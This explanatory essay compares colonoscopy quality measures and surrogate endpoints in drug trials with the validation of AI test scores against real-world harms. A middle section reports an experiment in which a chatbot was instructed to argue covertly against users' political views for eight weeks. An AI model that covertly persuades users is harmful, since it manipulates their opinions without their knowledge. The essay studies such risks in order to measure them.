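| People screened to prevent one bowel cancer | 78 | 103 | 125 |

Random invitation removes one doubt about the Kaiser results, namely whether high detectors only seemed better because they worked in healthier towns. If so, their uninvited controls would have been healthier too, and the comparison would have cancelled out the advantage. But cancer rates among the controls hardly varied.

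The third and fourth rows suggest that the protection provided by low detectors faded after ten years, while that provided by high detectors lasted. The estimates are imprecise, but we would expect this pattern if small adenomas take more than a decade to become dangerous, because the high detectors' advantage came mostly from finding adenomas under a centimetre. This partly answers the complaint that the ADR gives equal credit for small and large growths.

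For cancers anywhere in the bowel, the differences between the three groups could have been due to chance. Sigmoidoscopy doesn't reach most of the bowel, so including cancers beyond its reach dilutes any effect. Although the trial had 167,882 participants, the comparison between good and poor detectors involved only 13 doctors.

### What comparisons between doctors cannot settle

Corley and colleagues observed doctors' adenoma detection rates (ADRs) rather than assigning them. A doctor with a high ADR may also insist on a cleaner bowel, remove growths more completely and call patients back sooner, and any of these habits could prevent cancers. The study had no data on how clean the bowel was or how far the doctor had advanced the scope, and Corley and colleagues accept that incomplete removal may explain part of their result.

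Suppose that complete removal halves a patient's risk, and that the highest-scoring doctors achieve it in 80% of patients and the lowest-scoring in 40%. Even if both groups missed exactly the same number of growths, the ratio of their patients' risks would be

(0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2) ÷ (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6) = 0.75

In this example, removal would account for about half of the gap between 1 and the observed 0.52. The true contribution is probably smaller, because doctors with a high ADR are not reliably better at removing growths.

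Repeat examinations are harder to rule out as an explanation. Doctors who find more adenomas send more patients for follow-up, which gives more chances to remove growths. Corley and colleagues reply that extra examinations should uncover more cancers, whereas these patients had fewer. That is only partly convincing, because follow-up can also prevent cancers. The British trial provides better evidence. High detectors sent 5.0% of the people they screened for regular follow-up and low detectors sent 3.6%, a difference that is probably too small to explain much.

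Inspection time is another possible explanation. *The impact of endoscopist performance and patient factors on distal adenoma detection*, also about sigmoidoscopy, tested whether seven predictors of adenoma detection were linked to later cancer. Apart from the doctor's ADR group, only the longest categories of insertion and withdrawal time were linked to it. Some doctors may achieve a high ADR by inspecting slowly, in which case inspection time is part of the ADR explanation rather than a rival to it.

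The studies also support conclusions about groups of doctors more firmly than about individuals, because each doctor's patients have so few interval cancers. The 27 doctors in Kaiser's top group averaged fewer than three cases each, too few to show whether any of them regularly missed serrated lesions.

Finally, evidence from long follow-up is old by the time researchers have it. The British doctors performed their examinations between 1994 and 1999, and the researchers counted cancers up to 2014. Doctors now have sharper cameras and prepare patients better. The Kaiser study is more recent, but its median follow-up was only 3.25 years, less than most adenomas take to become cancers.

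Corley and colleagues called for studies of whether raising a doctor's adenoma detection rate improves outcomes. *Increased Rate of Adenoma Detection Associates With Reduced Risk of Colorectal Cancer* (2017) examined that question in Poland.

### Comparing AI tests with everyday use

To run the same check on an AI safety score, researchers would need a model's score from before release and a measure of what happened once people used it. Political persuasion is one area where they have started to compare the two.

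The usual test is a survey experiment. Researchers pay people to discuss a political question with a chatbot instructed to change their minds, then measure their opinions. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models this way on 19,145 people. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems reliably beat championship debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for a children's charity. The donations were real money, but the researchers had arranged the conversations.

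Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured persuasion in a test and in everyday use within one experiment. They built a general-purpose chatbot, and 3,160 American voters used it for planning trips, checking facts and whatever else they liked. After four weeks, the researchers randomly divided the users into three groups:

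- The covert group spent eight weeks with a chatbot that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.
- The open group used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks, and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.
- The control group used the unmodified chatbot and finished with a conversation about autumn.

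The single open conversation moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by 21 percentage points in the direction argued. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved it by 1 point, though the data are compatible with effects from 1.6 points in the opposite direction to 3.7 points in the direction argued. On a finer scale that combined three questions, the effect was 0.36 standard deviations for the open conversation and 0.034 for the covert persuasion.

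### Why the two results differ

The groups differed in much more than duration, so the results don't show that eight weeks of persuasion is weaker than ten minutes of it. In the covert group, the chatbot never mentioned basic income to 40% of people. After five weeks it had mentioned it to only a third of the group, so the researchers added suggested topics and an economic news story to the site to create more openings. The subject still came up in only 3.4% of the group's conversations.

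The chatbot was instructed to bring up basic income in passing, at most once in a conversation. When it did, the sentences naming basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat, where the chatbot could argue at length and answer objections.

The open group also answered the questions straight after the chat, while many people in the covert group had last encountered an argument days or weeks earlier. People in the open group could see that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

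The data allow a rough estimate of how much each difference matters. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that share gives the effect on the people it reached:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 = 0.07 standard deviations

Lack of exposure therefore explains a factor of about two. Even among people who heard the argument, the effect was only a fifth as large as that of the open chat.

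Fading probably explains some of the remaining gap. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with a chatbot that quietly favoured it. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. If the open chat's effect faded at the same pace, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.22 in three weeks, still three times the covert effect on those it reached. The rest of the gap is presumably because a sustained argument persuades people more than a passing remark does.

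These figures show that a forecast based on a test score can be far too high. Yu and colleagues proposed weighting AI test results by how often the situation arises in real use. Here, that would mean multiplying 0.36 by the 51% of people reached, for a forecast of 0.18. The true effect was less than a fifth of that, because the conversations in everyday use also differed in kind from those in the test.

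Velez and colleagues also tested whether people who had more persuasive conversations were persuaded more. They used people's conversations from before the experiment to predict how many openings the chatbot would get. The third of users with the most predicted openings had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the lowest third, but were no more persuaded. This is a weak test because the two groups differed by only about one brief mention per person.

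The experiment is a limited guide to late harm. It lasted only eight weeks, although weekly surveys gave no sign that the effect was building up. The participants knew they were in a study, and few Americans have firm views on the topic, which should have made persuasion easier. A company could also train a model to persuade instead of just instructing it to. But a company whose chatbot persuaded more forcefully might lose customers. Users found even this restrained chatbot slightly more biased than the unmodified one, and they were less willing to keep using it.

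Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasive power measured in studies has not carried over to the real world. Velez and colleagues' results fit that view. But no registry records changed opinions, and a one-point shift would be very hard to spot in an election result, so the lack of visible cases is weak evidence that the effect is zero.

### What a full check of an AI score would require

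Velez and colleagues showed that a test can greatly overstate the size of an effect. Their experiment doesn't show whether the test ranks models correctly, as the registry studies did for groups of doctors. A model that scores twice as high as another in a survey experiment might still be twice as persuasive in everyday use, even if both effects are small there. To find out, researchers would have to measure the everyday persuasiveness of many models and compare it with the models' test scores.

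The small number of models is a serious constraint. With seven models, as in Chen and colleagues' tests, a correlation between score and harm must exceed 0.75 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, whereas 0.17 would be enough with 136 doctors. Millions of extra users would make the estimate of each model's harm rate more precise, but there would still be only seven models to compare.

A model's general ability can also make a safety measure look more predictive than it is. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, cite evidence that scores on safety benchmarks often rise with general ability. If newer models have better safety scores and fewer recorded harms, the scores might have predicted the harms, or the newer models might just be more capable overall, including at understanding what a user wants. Separating these explanations would require comparing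 models of similar ability with different safety scores.

For some harms, researchers can't run the final comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues consider how much a model helps someone do deliberate damage, such as making a biological weapon. Nobody can ethically ask volunteers to try this, so researchers use harmless tasks that require similar skills. Vaccaro and colleagues propose first checking that performance on one harmless task predicts performance on others like it, for example by explaining at least 25% of the variation (a correlation of 0.5).

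That is a sensible minimum, but it would still be an assumption that the result carries over from harmless tasks to the dangerous one. The equivalent in colonoscopy would be to show that the ADR predicts what a second doctor finds, without ever checking it against cancers.

Lost skill is easier to study, because the harm occurs in ordinary life and exams already record it. By linking AI tutors' logs to pupils' exam marks, researchers could check whether marks fall steadily as a tutor gives full solutions more often.

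Even with only a few tutors, researchers could get thousands of data points by comparing pupils who received more full solutions with pupils who received fewer. But pupils who keep asking for the solution may already have been struggling.

An AI developer that keeps its old models can give them a test that didn't exist when they were in use. Researchers could then compare the new scores with harms already on record, without waiting years for new ones. New measures are harder to apply to past colonoscopies. If someone had invented a better measure of detection in 2014, Corley and colleagues could have applied it to doctors' work from 1998 only if the old records contained the necessary details.

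## Testing whether improving the measure reduces the harm

The registry studies show that patients of doctors with high adenoma detection rates (ADRs) go on to have fewer cancers. A clinic that trains its doctors to find more adenomas also assumes that raising a doctor's rate reduces cancer among her patients, which does not follow from the registry finding.

A proxy measure has intervention-level validity if changes that improve the measure also improve the outcome. Researchers have to judge this across many changes, because even if one change improves both, the next may work differently.

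### The seven-minute rule

In a colonoscopy, withdrawal time is how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the tube back out. *Colonoscopic withdrawal times and adenoma detection during screening colonoscopy* (2006) compared 12 experienced doctors in one US practice. In examinations where they removed nothing, their times ranged from 3.1 to 16.8 minutes. Doctors who averaged at least six minutes found growths, mostly adenomas, in 28.3% of screened patients, compared with 11.8% for faster doctors. For advanced growths, the rates were 6.4% and 2.6%.

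Telling doctors to slow down, as these results suggest doing, did not significantly increase the number of polyps found at one Boston hospital. Sawhney, Cury and colleagues (2008), in *Effect of institution-wide policy of colonoscopy withdrawal time*, report that the hospital asked all 42 of its doctors to spend at least seven minutes withdrawing the colonoscope. Across 23,910 colonoscopies, compliance rose from 65% to almost 100%. The number of polyps found per colonoscopy, 0.48 at the start, did not rise significantly overall, for small, medium or large polyps taken separately, or in screening or follow-up examinations alone.

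If time itself had caused the gap between doctors in the 2006 study, bringing the remaining 35% of examinations up to the target should have raised detection by about a quarter, to roughly 0.60 polyps per colonoscopy. This estimate is crude because the two studies counted different things and used different time limits, but a rise of that size would have been hard to miss.

The slower doctors in 2006 probably found more because they were looking carefully, which takes time. A doctor required to spend seven minutes withdrawing the tube can do so without looking any more carefully. But the Boston result is limited because Sawhney and colleagues counted all polyps, including harmless ones, and so could have missed a modest rise in adenomas. They also had no comparison hospital.

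The practice that supplied the 2006 data had more success. *Effect of a time-dependent colonoscopic withdrawal protocol on adenoma detection* (2008) reports that the doctors there adopted a minimum withdrawal time of eight minutes and specific inspection techniques. They aimed to spend two minutes on each segment of the bowel, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research. The share of screened patients found to have a growth rose from 23.5% to 34.7%. The number of advanced growths found rose from 5.5 to 8.0 per hundred patients, although more than half of that gain came from growths of 9 millimetres or less.

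Because the doctors changed their timing and their technique together, we can't tell which change helped. Doctors who still averaged less than eight minutes found growths in 23.3% of patients, about the same as the practice's old rate. But the doctors who kept to the time may also have taken the techniques most seriously. I read the two 2008 studies as suggesting that a minimum time does little unless doctors also change how they look for growths, but both are before-and-after comparisons at single institutions.

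Larger studies have confirmed that slower doctors find more adenomas. *Association Between Colonoscopy Withdrawal Time and Adenoma Detection* covers 31,780 colonoscopies. Removing a growth makes an examination longer, so long examinations would contain more adenomas even if extra time didn't help doctors find them. The researchers therefore also timed each doctor using only examinations that found no polyp. Across 107 doctors, inspection time still had a correlation of 0.46 with adenoma detection. This result compares different doctors, so it doesn't show what would happen if a fast doctor slowed down.

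Specialist societies still recommend inspecting the bowel for at least six minutes during a colonoscopy, according to *Colonoscopy Quality Indicators in Transition*. That is a sensible minimum, but a doctor can meet it and still do the inspection badly.

### When Polish doctors raised their rates

For the ADR, the most direct evidence comes from Poland's national screening programme, which gave doctors feedback on their results every year. *Increased Rate of Adenoma Detection Associates With Reduced Risk of Colorectal Cancer* covers 146,860 colonoscopies that 294 doctors performed between 2004 and 2008. Michal Kaminski and colleagues used the national cancer registry to find cancers diagnosed after the colonoscopies.

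The researchers divided the doctors' annual adenoma detection rates into fifths. The lowest fifth ended at 11.21% and the highest began above 24.56%, according to NEJM Clinician's *The first study to directly link improvement in the adenoma detection rate*. Doctors counted as having increased their rate if they moved up at least one fifth or stayed in the highest, and 219 of the 294 did.

Compared with patients of the other doctors, patients of these doctors had a hazard ratio of 0.63 for interval cancer (95% interval 0.45–0.88) and 0.50 for death from interval cancer (0.27–0.95). Both estimates are fairly imprecise because the study recorded 168 interval cancers and 44 deaths.

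MDedge's *Improved adenoma detection rate found protective against interval cancers, death* reports that interval cancers fell from 25.3 per 100,000 person-years to 7.1 where doctors eventually reached the highest fifth for adenoma detection rate, and to 4.5 where they were in it throughout. The drop to 7.1 amounts to nearly two fewer cancers per thousand patients over ten years. Tears in the bowel wall, a risk of the procedure, did not become more common as detection rose. Kaminski and his colleagues concluded that their findings "prove the causal relationship" between doctors' adenoma detection rates and interval cancer.

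### Why the Polish study falls short of proof

Nobody randomly assigned the Polish doctors to improve. Feedback may have improved their other habits along with their adenoma detection rates. If so, raising those rates another way might prevent fewer cancers.

The definition of an increase is a separate problem because it includes doctors who stayed in the highest fifth, even if their rates had not changed. Their patients had the fewest cancers of all, so including these doctors partly repeats the earlier comparison between good and poor doctors. The figure of 7.1 for doctors who reached the highest fifth is more relevant, although those doctors may have differed in other ways from the ones who never reached it.

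Chance must also account for many of the recorded increases. The doctors averaged about 500 colonoscopies each over two to five years, or between 100 and 250 a year. For a true adenoma detection rate (ADR) of 15%, the 95% margin of error on a single year's ADR is between 4 and 7 percentage points, while the middle fifths were only about 4 points wide. Random movement between fifths would normally make a real effect look smaller, so it is no reason to dismiss the result, but it does mean that the hazard ratio of 0.63 can't be tied to a specific amount of improvement in skill.

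MDedge also notes that the researchers had no control group and no data on withdrawal times. They therefore could not show that the feedback caused the improvement, or tell whether doctors improved by slowing down. The registry probably misses about 10% of cancers, which would bias the comparison only if it missed more of them in one group than in the other.

A randomised trial of training would be better evidence, but it would have to be very large. If 75% of trained doctors improved, compared with 50% of untrained ones, and improvement multiplied the cancer rate among a doctor's patients by 0.63, the hazard ratio between the trained and untrained groups would be only about 0.89. By the usual formula for comparing two groups, the trial would need about 2,200 interval cancers. At the Polish rate, observing that many would take more than 11 million person-years, compared with 0.9 million in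 the Polish study.

Helping doctors raise their ADRs through feedback therefore probably prevents cancers, though this has not been proven. The result doesn't necessarily apply to other ways of raising the rate, such as computer-aided detection (CADe).

### What a proxy has to capture

Statisticians studied this problem in drug trials, where they call a proxy measure a surrogate endpoint. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a demanding criterion. Once researchers know how the proxy has changed, knowing which treatment a patient received should not help them predict the outcome:

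rate of harm, given the proxy and the treatment = rate of harm, given the proxy alone

For colonoscopy, this test compares doctors who received feedback with doctors who have the same ADR but received none. If feedback prevents cancer only by raising the ADR, the two groups' patients should have the same cancer rate. If feedback also leads doctors to remove growths more completely, their patients will have a lower rate, and the ADR fails the criterion because it misses part of the benefit.

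Prentice emphasised that a proxy can be suitable for comparing some treatments but not others. Blood pressure might be a useful proxy for heart disease when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but it is unlikely to be useful when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, the ADR could be a good guide to the value of a training course but a poor guide to the value of a new camera.

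His main example, breast cancer screening, shows how difficult the criterion is to meet. To count advanced cancers instead of waiting for deaths, researchers would have to define "advanced" broadly enough that women without such a cancer had almost no risk of dying from the disease. But the definition would also have to be narrow enough that women with an advanced cancer faced the same risk whether or not they had been screened. A definition that meets one requirement may fail the other.

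### The heart drugs that improved the proxy

In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Patients with these heartbeats had almost four times the rate of death from cardiac complications, so it seemed reasonable to expect that drugs that suppressed them would save lives. The US Food and Drug Administration approved three drugs because they suppressed irregular heartbeats (Molenberghs, Alonso and colleagues, 2014, *Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Studies*).

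The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that expectation. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), researchers first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients, and the drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727. The researchers then randomly assigned those 1,727 patients to a drug or a placebo, so everyone in the comparison had already shown an improvement in the proxy.

After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). That is about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The researchers stopped giving the two drugs. Extra heartbeats were a real warning sign, but the drugs evidently also did something dangerous that the count of extra heartbeats did not reflect.

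Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named this kind of result the surrogate paradox in *Criteria for surrogate end points*. In this paradox, a treatment improves the proxy, and a better proxy improves the outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. They showed that this can happen even when the proxy meets several formal definitions of a good surrogate.

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions, proposed by the statistician Tyler VanderWeele, for judging the danger in advance. Each has a counterpart in colonoscopy:

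- Could the treatment cause harm by a route that bypasses the proxy? Doctors under pressure to find more adenomas might cause more tears in the bowel, although the Polish doctors did not.
- Could something else explain the link between proxy and outcome? Careful doctors might have high ADRs and also prevent cancers in other ways.
- Could the treatment improve the proxy in people whose outcome doesn't depend on it? Training might help doctors find tiny adenomas mainly in patients who would never have developed cancer.

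AI tutoring has already produced a similar pattern. In the trial with high-school mathematics students, the plain GPT-4 tutor raised practice scores but lowered unaided exam scores. A developer who used practice scores as the proxy for learning would have chosen a tutor that left students worse off.

Newer methods try to estimate how likely the surrogate paradox is in a new study that measures only the proxy. Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, base the estimate on one earlier study that measured both proxy and outcome, and allow the relationship between proxy and outcome to differ somewhat in the new study. Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, use several completed studies instead of one. Both methods still require somebody to have measured the real outcome at least once.

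### Checking a proxy across many trials

Prentice's criterion is hard to verify in a single trial. Researchers have to show that the treatment has no remaining effect on the outcome once they account for the proxy, and a small trial may miss a real effect. A single trial also provides only one estimate of the effect on the proxy and one of the effect on the outcome, so researchers cannot use it to check whether larger effects on the proxy go with larger effects on the outcome.

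Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues proposed combining many trials and calculating two correlations (*The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, 2000). The first is between the proxy and the outcome in individual patients. The second, which measures intervention-level validity, is between each treatment's effect on the proxy and its effect on the outcome.

A measure can predict an outcome for individuals even when a treatment's effect on the measure is a poor guide to its effect on the outcome. *Individual- and trial-level surrogacy in colorectal cancer* (Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues, 2008) describes trials in which patients whose tumours shrank lived longer, yet a treatment's effect on shrinkage was a very poor guide to its effect on survival. A doctor could reasonably take shrinkage as good news for a patient, but a regulator should not have approved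 a new drug because it shrank tumours.

Another proxy did much better. In ten trials of treatments for early bowel cancer, with 10,255 patients, Buyse and colleagues used the time until the cancer returned or the patient died as a proxy for overall survival. The two measures had a correlation of 0.96 in patients, and the treatment effects on them had a correlation of 0.94 across trials. They calculated that a new treatment would have to reduce the rate of recurrence or death by at least 7% before researchers could predict a survival benefit.

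However, a single small trial can greatly change a correlation based on only ten trials. In advanced bowel cancer, a similar proxy had a correlation of 0.99 across ten trials, but this fell to 0.74 when the researchers left out one trial with 150 patients.

The Polish study provides at most one such pair for the ADR, and it did not use random assignment. To establish intervention-level validity, researchers would need to know how several other ways of raising the ADR affect cancer, and studying each one would take years of follow-up.

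### Why agreement with human judges is not enough

Companies that build products on language models often change those products, for example by rewriting instructions or switching models. They can score each change quickly on a fixed set of tasks, often with another language model as the judge. They can also run an A/B test, a live experiment that gives the new version to randomly chosen users and compares their results with those of users on the old version. A/B tests are slower, so companies would like to know when they can skip them.

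*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies the ideas from drug trials to this decision, treating each product change as a trial. Companies usually validate a test by checking whether the judge agrees with people, or whether the test ranks whole models as people do. Neither check shows whether changes that raise the score also help users. The table compares these kinds of evidence with their nearest equivalents in colonoscopy.

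| What researchers compare | Evidence for an AI test | Equivalent in colonoscopy |
|---|---|---|
| Single results | The judge agrees with human graders | Pathologists agree on which growths are adenomas |
| Whole systems or people | Models with higher scores are the ones people prefer | Doctors with higher ADRs have fewer interval cancers among their patients |
| Changes | Changes that raise the score also improve results for users | Changes that raise the ADR also reduce cancer |

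Schultzberg's main example is an AI agent that answers customers' questions. The judge checks whether each reply solves the problem correctly under the company's policy. The outcome that matters is whether the customer manages without a human agent and doesn't write again within seven days. If a change made replies more thorough but much longer, the judge and human graders could both rate the new replies as more correct, while customers gave up reading and asked for a person.

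A test score can fully explain the outcome within each live experiment and still be useless for predicting the outcome of the next experiment. Schultzberg proves this with an artificial case in which every change raises the score by 1 or 2 points and moves the outcome by +1 or −1, independently of the score. Within any one change, users' outcomes depend only on their scores, so Prentice's criterion holds. But the direction of that dependence varies from change to change, and a company that sees a higher score still has a 50% chance of making the outcome worse.

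A judge can also be wrong about which version is better. Schultzberg considers a judge that recognises 90% of good replies and 95% of bad ones. If it is equally accurate for both versions, it shrinks every difference between them by 15%, which is harmless. But it might recognise only 87% of the new version's good replies, perhaps because of their style. If 63% of the old version's replies and 65% of the new version's are good, the real improvement of 2 percentage points then appears as a loss of 0.25 points. Adding more test questions would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it.

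### Correcting for noise on both sides

A company can check whether score gains predict real gains by looking back at changes for which it has results from both a test and a live experiment. Both results are estimates from limited samples, and sampling noise makes the relationship between them look weaker than it is.

In Schultzberg's example, the true squared correlation is 0.6, meaning that the true effects on the score explain 60% of the variation in the true effects on customers. The effects on the score have a variance of 4, and measurement error adds 1. The effects on customers have a variance of 0.09, and error in the live experiments adds another 0.09. The share of each observed variance that is real is therefore

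test score: 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8

live experiment: 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5

and the squared correlation that the company sees is

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

A company that did not correct the 0.24 might abandon a useful test. The correction works because independent errors increase the variance of both sets of estimates without changing their covariance, a measure of how much they move together. The squared covariance is 0.216. Dividing it by the product of the two observed variances, 5 and 0.18, gives 0.24. The company can estimate the error variances from its sample sizes and subtract them, which leaves 4 and 0.09. Dividing 0.216 by the product of these gives 0.6 again.

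The correction can go badly wrong if the errors in the score and the outcome are correlated, for instance because the company calculates both from the same customer conversations. In one of Schultzberg's simulations, where the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the corrected value averaged 0.98 when the true value was 0.6, which would lead the company to trust the test far too much.

### A rule for releasing, testing or dropping a change

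Schultzberg turns the corrected relationship into a rule. The company first decides how much risk it will accept that a change it releases has no benefit or does harm, say 10%. In the example, the average change raises the score by 0.5 points and the share of problems solved by 0.05 points. Each further point of score predicts another 0.093 points of real improvement:

predicted improvement = 0.05 + 0.093 × (score gain − 0.5)

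True effects vary around this prediction with a standard deviation of 0.216 points. For the risk to be only 10%, the prediction must be 1.28 standard deviations above zero, or about 0.277 points. A score gain of 2.94 points is just enough. The same reasoning for harmful changes gives a lower threshold of −3.02, so the company should

- release the change if the score rises by at least 2.94 points;
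- drop it if the score falls by at least 3.02 points;
- run a live experiment if the result lies in between.

A gain of 2 points might look like a clear success, but by this formula there is still about a 19% chance that the change does customers no good. The stronger the relationship between score and outcome, the more live experiments the company can skip:

| True squared correlation | Score gain needed for release | Released | Dropped | Live experiment |
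|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 points | 2.6% | 0.4% | 97.0% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 points | 13.7% | 5.8% | 80.5% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 points | 27.3% | 16.0% | 56.7% |

These figures assume that the effects follow a normal distribution and that the company knows the relationship exactly. In practice, it has to estimate the relationship from past changes. When Schultzberg simulated this with a 5% limit, 20% of companies with 100 past changes ended up with a rule that exceeded the limit, compared with 6% of those with 400. The company also has to keep testing a random sample of the changes it releases so that it continues to learn how they turn out.

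The past changes must also be of the same kind as the new one. Schultzberg constructs an example with two kinds of change. Within each kind, changes in the score do not predict changes in the outcome. But because one kind tends to raise both score and outcome and the other tends to lower both, pooling them produces a squared correlation of 0.81. Someone could make a similar error by validating a safety score on comparisons between old models and much more capable new ones, then using it to judge small adjustments to a single model.

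### A trial run on 183 headlines

Schultzberg tried the method on public data from Upworthy, a US media site that had shown readers different headlines for the same article and counted their clicks. After exclusions, 183 independent headline changes remained. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, rated from 0 to 100 how clearly each headline described what readers would get.

Both the ratings and the click rates were fairly precise, so noise could not have hidden a strong relationship. Even after correction for noise, the squared correlation was only 0.023. The rule required a rating gain of 134 points to release a headline without a live experiment. The largest possible gain was 100, so all 183 changes went to a live experiment.

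The rule did not release anything on the basis of a useless score, which is reassuring. But the result is weak evidence about AI tests in general, because the judge rated clarity while the outcome was clicks, and a clear headline may give away the point and leave readers with less reason to click. A judge asked to predict clicks might have done better.

### Applying the method to late harms

Schultzberg has in mind short-term product outcomes, such as engagement, revenue and problems solved within a week. None of these is a harm that appears years later, and some could improve while such a harm gets worse. A pupil who returns every evening to have a chatbot do her homework would count as a success on engagement, even if she were learning less.

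To apply the method to lost skill, researchers would need to estimate the effects of many different changes to an AI tutor on both an early measure and later exam marks. Each change would require about 3,100 randomly assigned pupils to detect a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation. Testing ten changes, to match the ten trials in each of the bowel-cancer analyses, would require about 31,000 pupils.

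A developer might try to save time by checking only that test gains predict results on an unaided quiz a month later, and relying on separate research showing that effects on the quiz predict effects on exams. But the uncertainty from the two steps adds up. If each step had a squared correlation of 0.6, and test gains were related to exam gains only through the quiz, the squared correlation between test gains and exam gains would be 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. With the other figures in Schultzberg's example unchanged, the gain needed for release would rise from 2.94 to about 4.3 points, and only about 4% of changes would reach it.

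## Setting thresholds and consequences

A clinic that measures its doctors' adenoma detection rates (ADRs) has to decide which scores are too low and what should happen to doctors who get them. US specialist societies have raised their minimum ADR twice since 2002. Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, tied doctors' pay to the score, dropped the measure for 2020 and later brought it back in a weaker form. AI developers and lawmakers also rely on thresholds, mostly with much less evidence to support them.

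### How the minimum rose from 20% to 35%

The task force that proposed the ADR in 2002 set the minimum just below the average share of people with adenomas in the screening studies it had. According to Rex, the task force did not want a minimum that nearly every doctor would fail, and it assumed, without proof, that improving the worst doctors would do the most good.

| Year | Minimum ADR | For men | For women | Examinations that count |
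|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 20% | 25% | 15% | Most patients aged 50 or over |
| 2015 | 25% | 30% | 20% | First screening only |
| 2024 | 35% | 40% | 30% | Screening, follow-up and symptoms, aged 45 or over |

Rex explains in *Adenoma Detection Rate Can Be Measured in Combined Screening, Surveillance, and Diagnostic* that the societies narrowed the measure to first screenings in 2006 because the 20% figure came from screening studies. They raised the minimum to 25% after Corley and colleagues found that cancer rates kept falling as detection rose above 30%.

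*ASGE/ACG Quality Task Force Updates Quality Indicators for Colonoscopy* (Rex, 2024) summarises the guidance that set the current 35% minimum. The wider definition, which adds follow-up examinations and patients with symptoms, accounts for little of the increase from 25%. Rates are higher in the first group and lower in the second, so the combined rate is usually close to the screening rate. Doctors had also improved. The average adenoma detection rate in large US registries had reached 39% by 2018, so a 25% minimum would have identified only the weakest doctors.

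Schoenfeld (2024), in *Quality Indicators for Colonoscopy*, notes that the people who wrote the guidance agreed on the targets among themselves after reviewing the research, without a specialist in grading evidence. Other experts could reasonably have chosen 30% or 40%.

### Why any cut-off is a policy choice

In the Kaiser data, each extra percentage point of ADR went with a 3% lower cancer rate, and the risk didn't drop suddenly at any score. By that estimate, patients of a doctor at 34% have about 6% more interval cancers than patients of a doctor at 36%, but only the first doctor falls below the current minimum. Doctors at 36% and 50% both pass, yet the second doctor's patients would have about a third fewer cancers, if the benefit continues that far up. When the societies set a minimum, they therefore also have to consider how many doctors they are willing to call inadequate and how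 much retraining clinics can provide.

Chance is most likely to change a result when a doctor's true rate is close to the threshold. Suppose a clinic sets the threshold at 35% and reviews each doctor after 250 examinations. A doctor whose true rate is 38% would fail about one review in six, and a doctor whose true rate is 32% would pass about one in six.

A minimum gives doctors who already meet it no reason to improve, so some guidelines add a higher target. The American Gastroenterological Association's *Strategies to improve quality of screening and surveillance colonoscopy* pairs a goal of 30% with an aspirational target of 35%. The other two US societies have since made 35% their minimum. Rex suggests an aspirational target for screening might approach 50%.

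The minimum may rise again. In GI & Hepatology News' *Expert weighs in on ADR-A as a colonoscopy quality metric*, Joseph Anderson, who led a study of more than 32,500 patients in New Hampshire, said his data supported 35% for now. But patients whose doctors had the highest rates had the lowest cancer risk, and he thought 45% might be recommended in the future.

### Feedback and publication

Private feedback is the mildest consequence. AGA advises clinics to tell doctors their rates at least once a year, or once they have done 250 screening colonoscopies. Those who miss the goal may consider inspecting the bowel for longer, studying how growths look or asking colleagues for comments. Under the firmer 2024 guidance, doctors below 35% should "undertake remedial measures", according to MDedge.

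Rex reports that feedback alone raises the ADR, and Schoenfeld cites a randomised trial in which automated feedback increased the detection of polyps. Automated feedback also takes less work. Schoenfeld's clinic, part of the US health system for veterans, used to compile report cards by hand from a sample of each doctor's examinations, but the system now has software that extracts the figures from medical records. A good doctor who falls below the threshold by chance loses some time and may feel a little embarrassed.

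Publishing detection rates has larger effects. Anderson wants doctors to share their rates with patients, who could then choose a better doctor. He also warns that practices with many follow-up examinations may report higher rates. A patient comparing two doctors would need to know about this difference in follow-up examinations and the margin of error, and a good doctor with an unlucky year could lose patients.

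### Why Medicare dropped the ADR

Medicare adjusts doctors' payments through its Merit-based Incentive Payment System (MIPS). An earlier programme gave doctors credit for reporting their adenoma detection rate (ADR), whatever it was, but under MIPS the rate itself counted. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, removed ADR from MIPS for 2020. *Adenoma detection rate removed from 2020 MIPS, or was it?* (Adams, Leiman and Mathews, MDedge, 2020) gives CMS's reasons and the specialist societies' replies, and is written from the societies' side.

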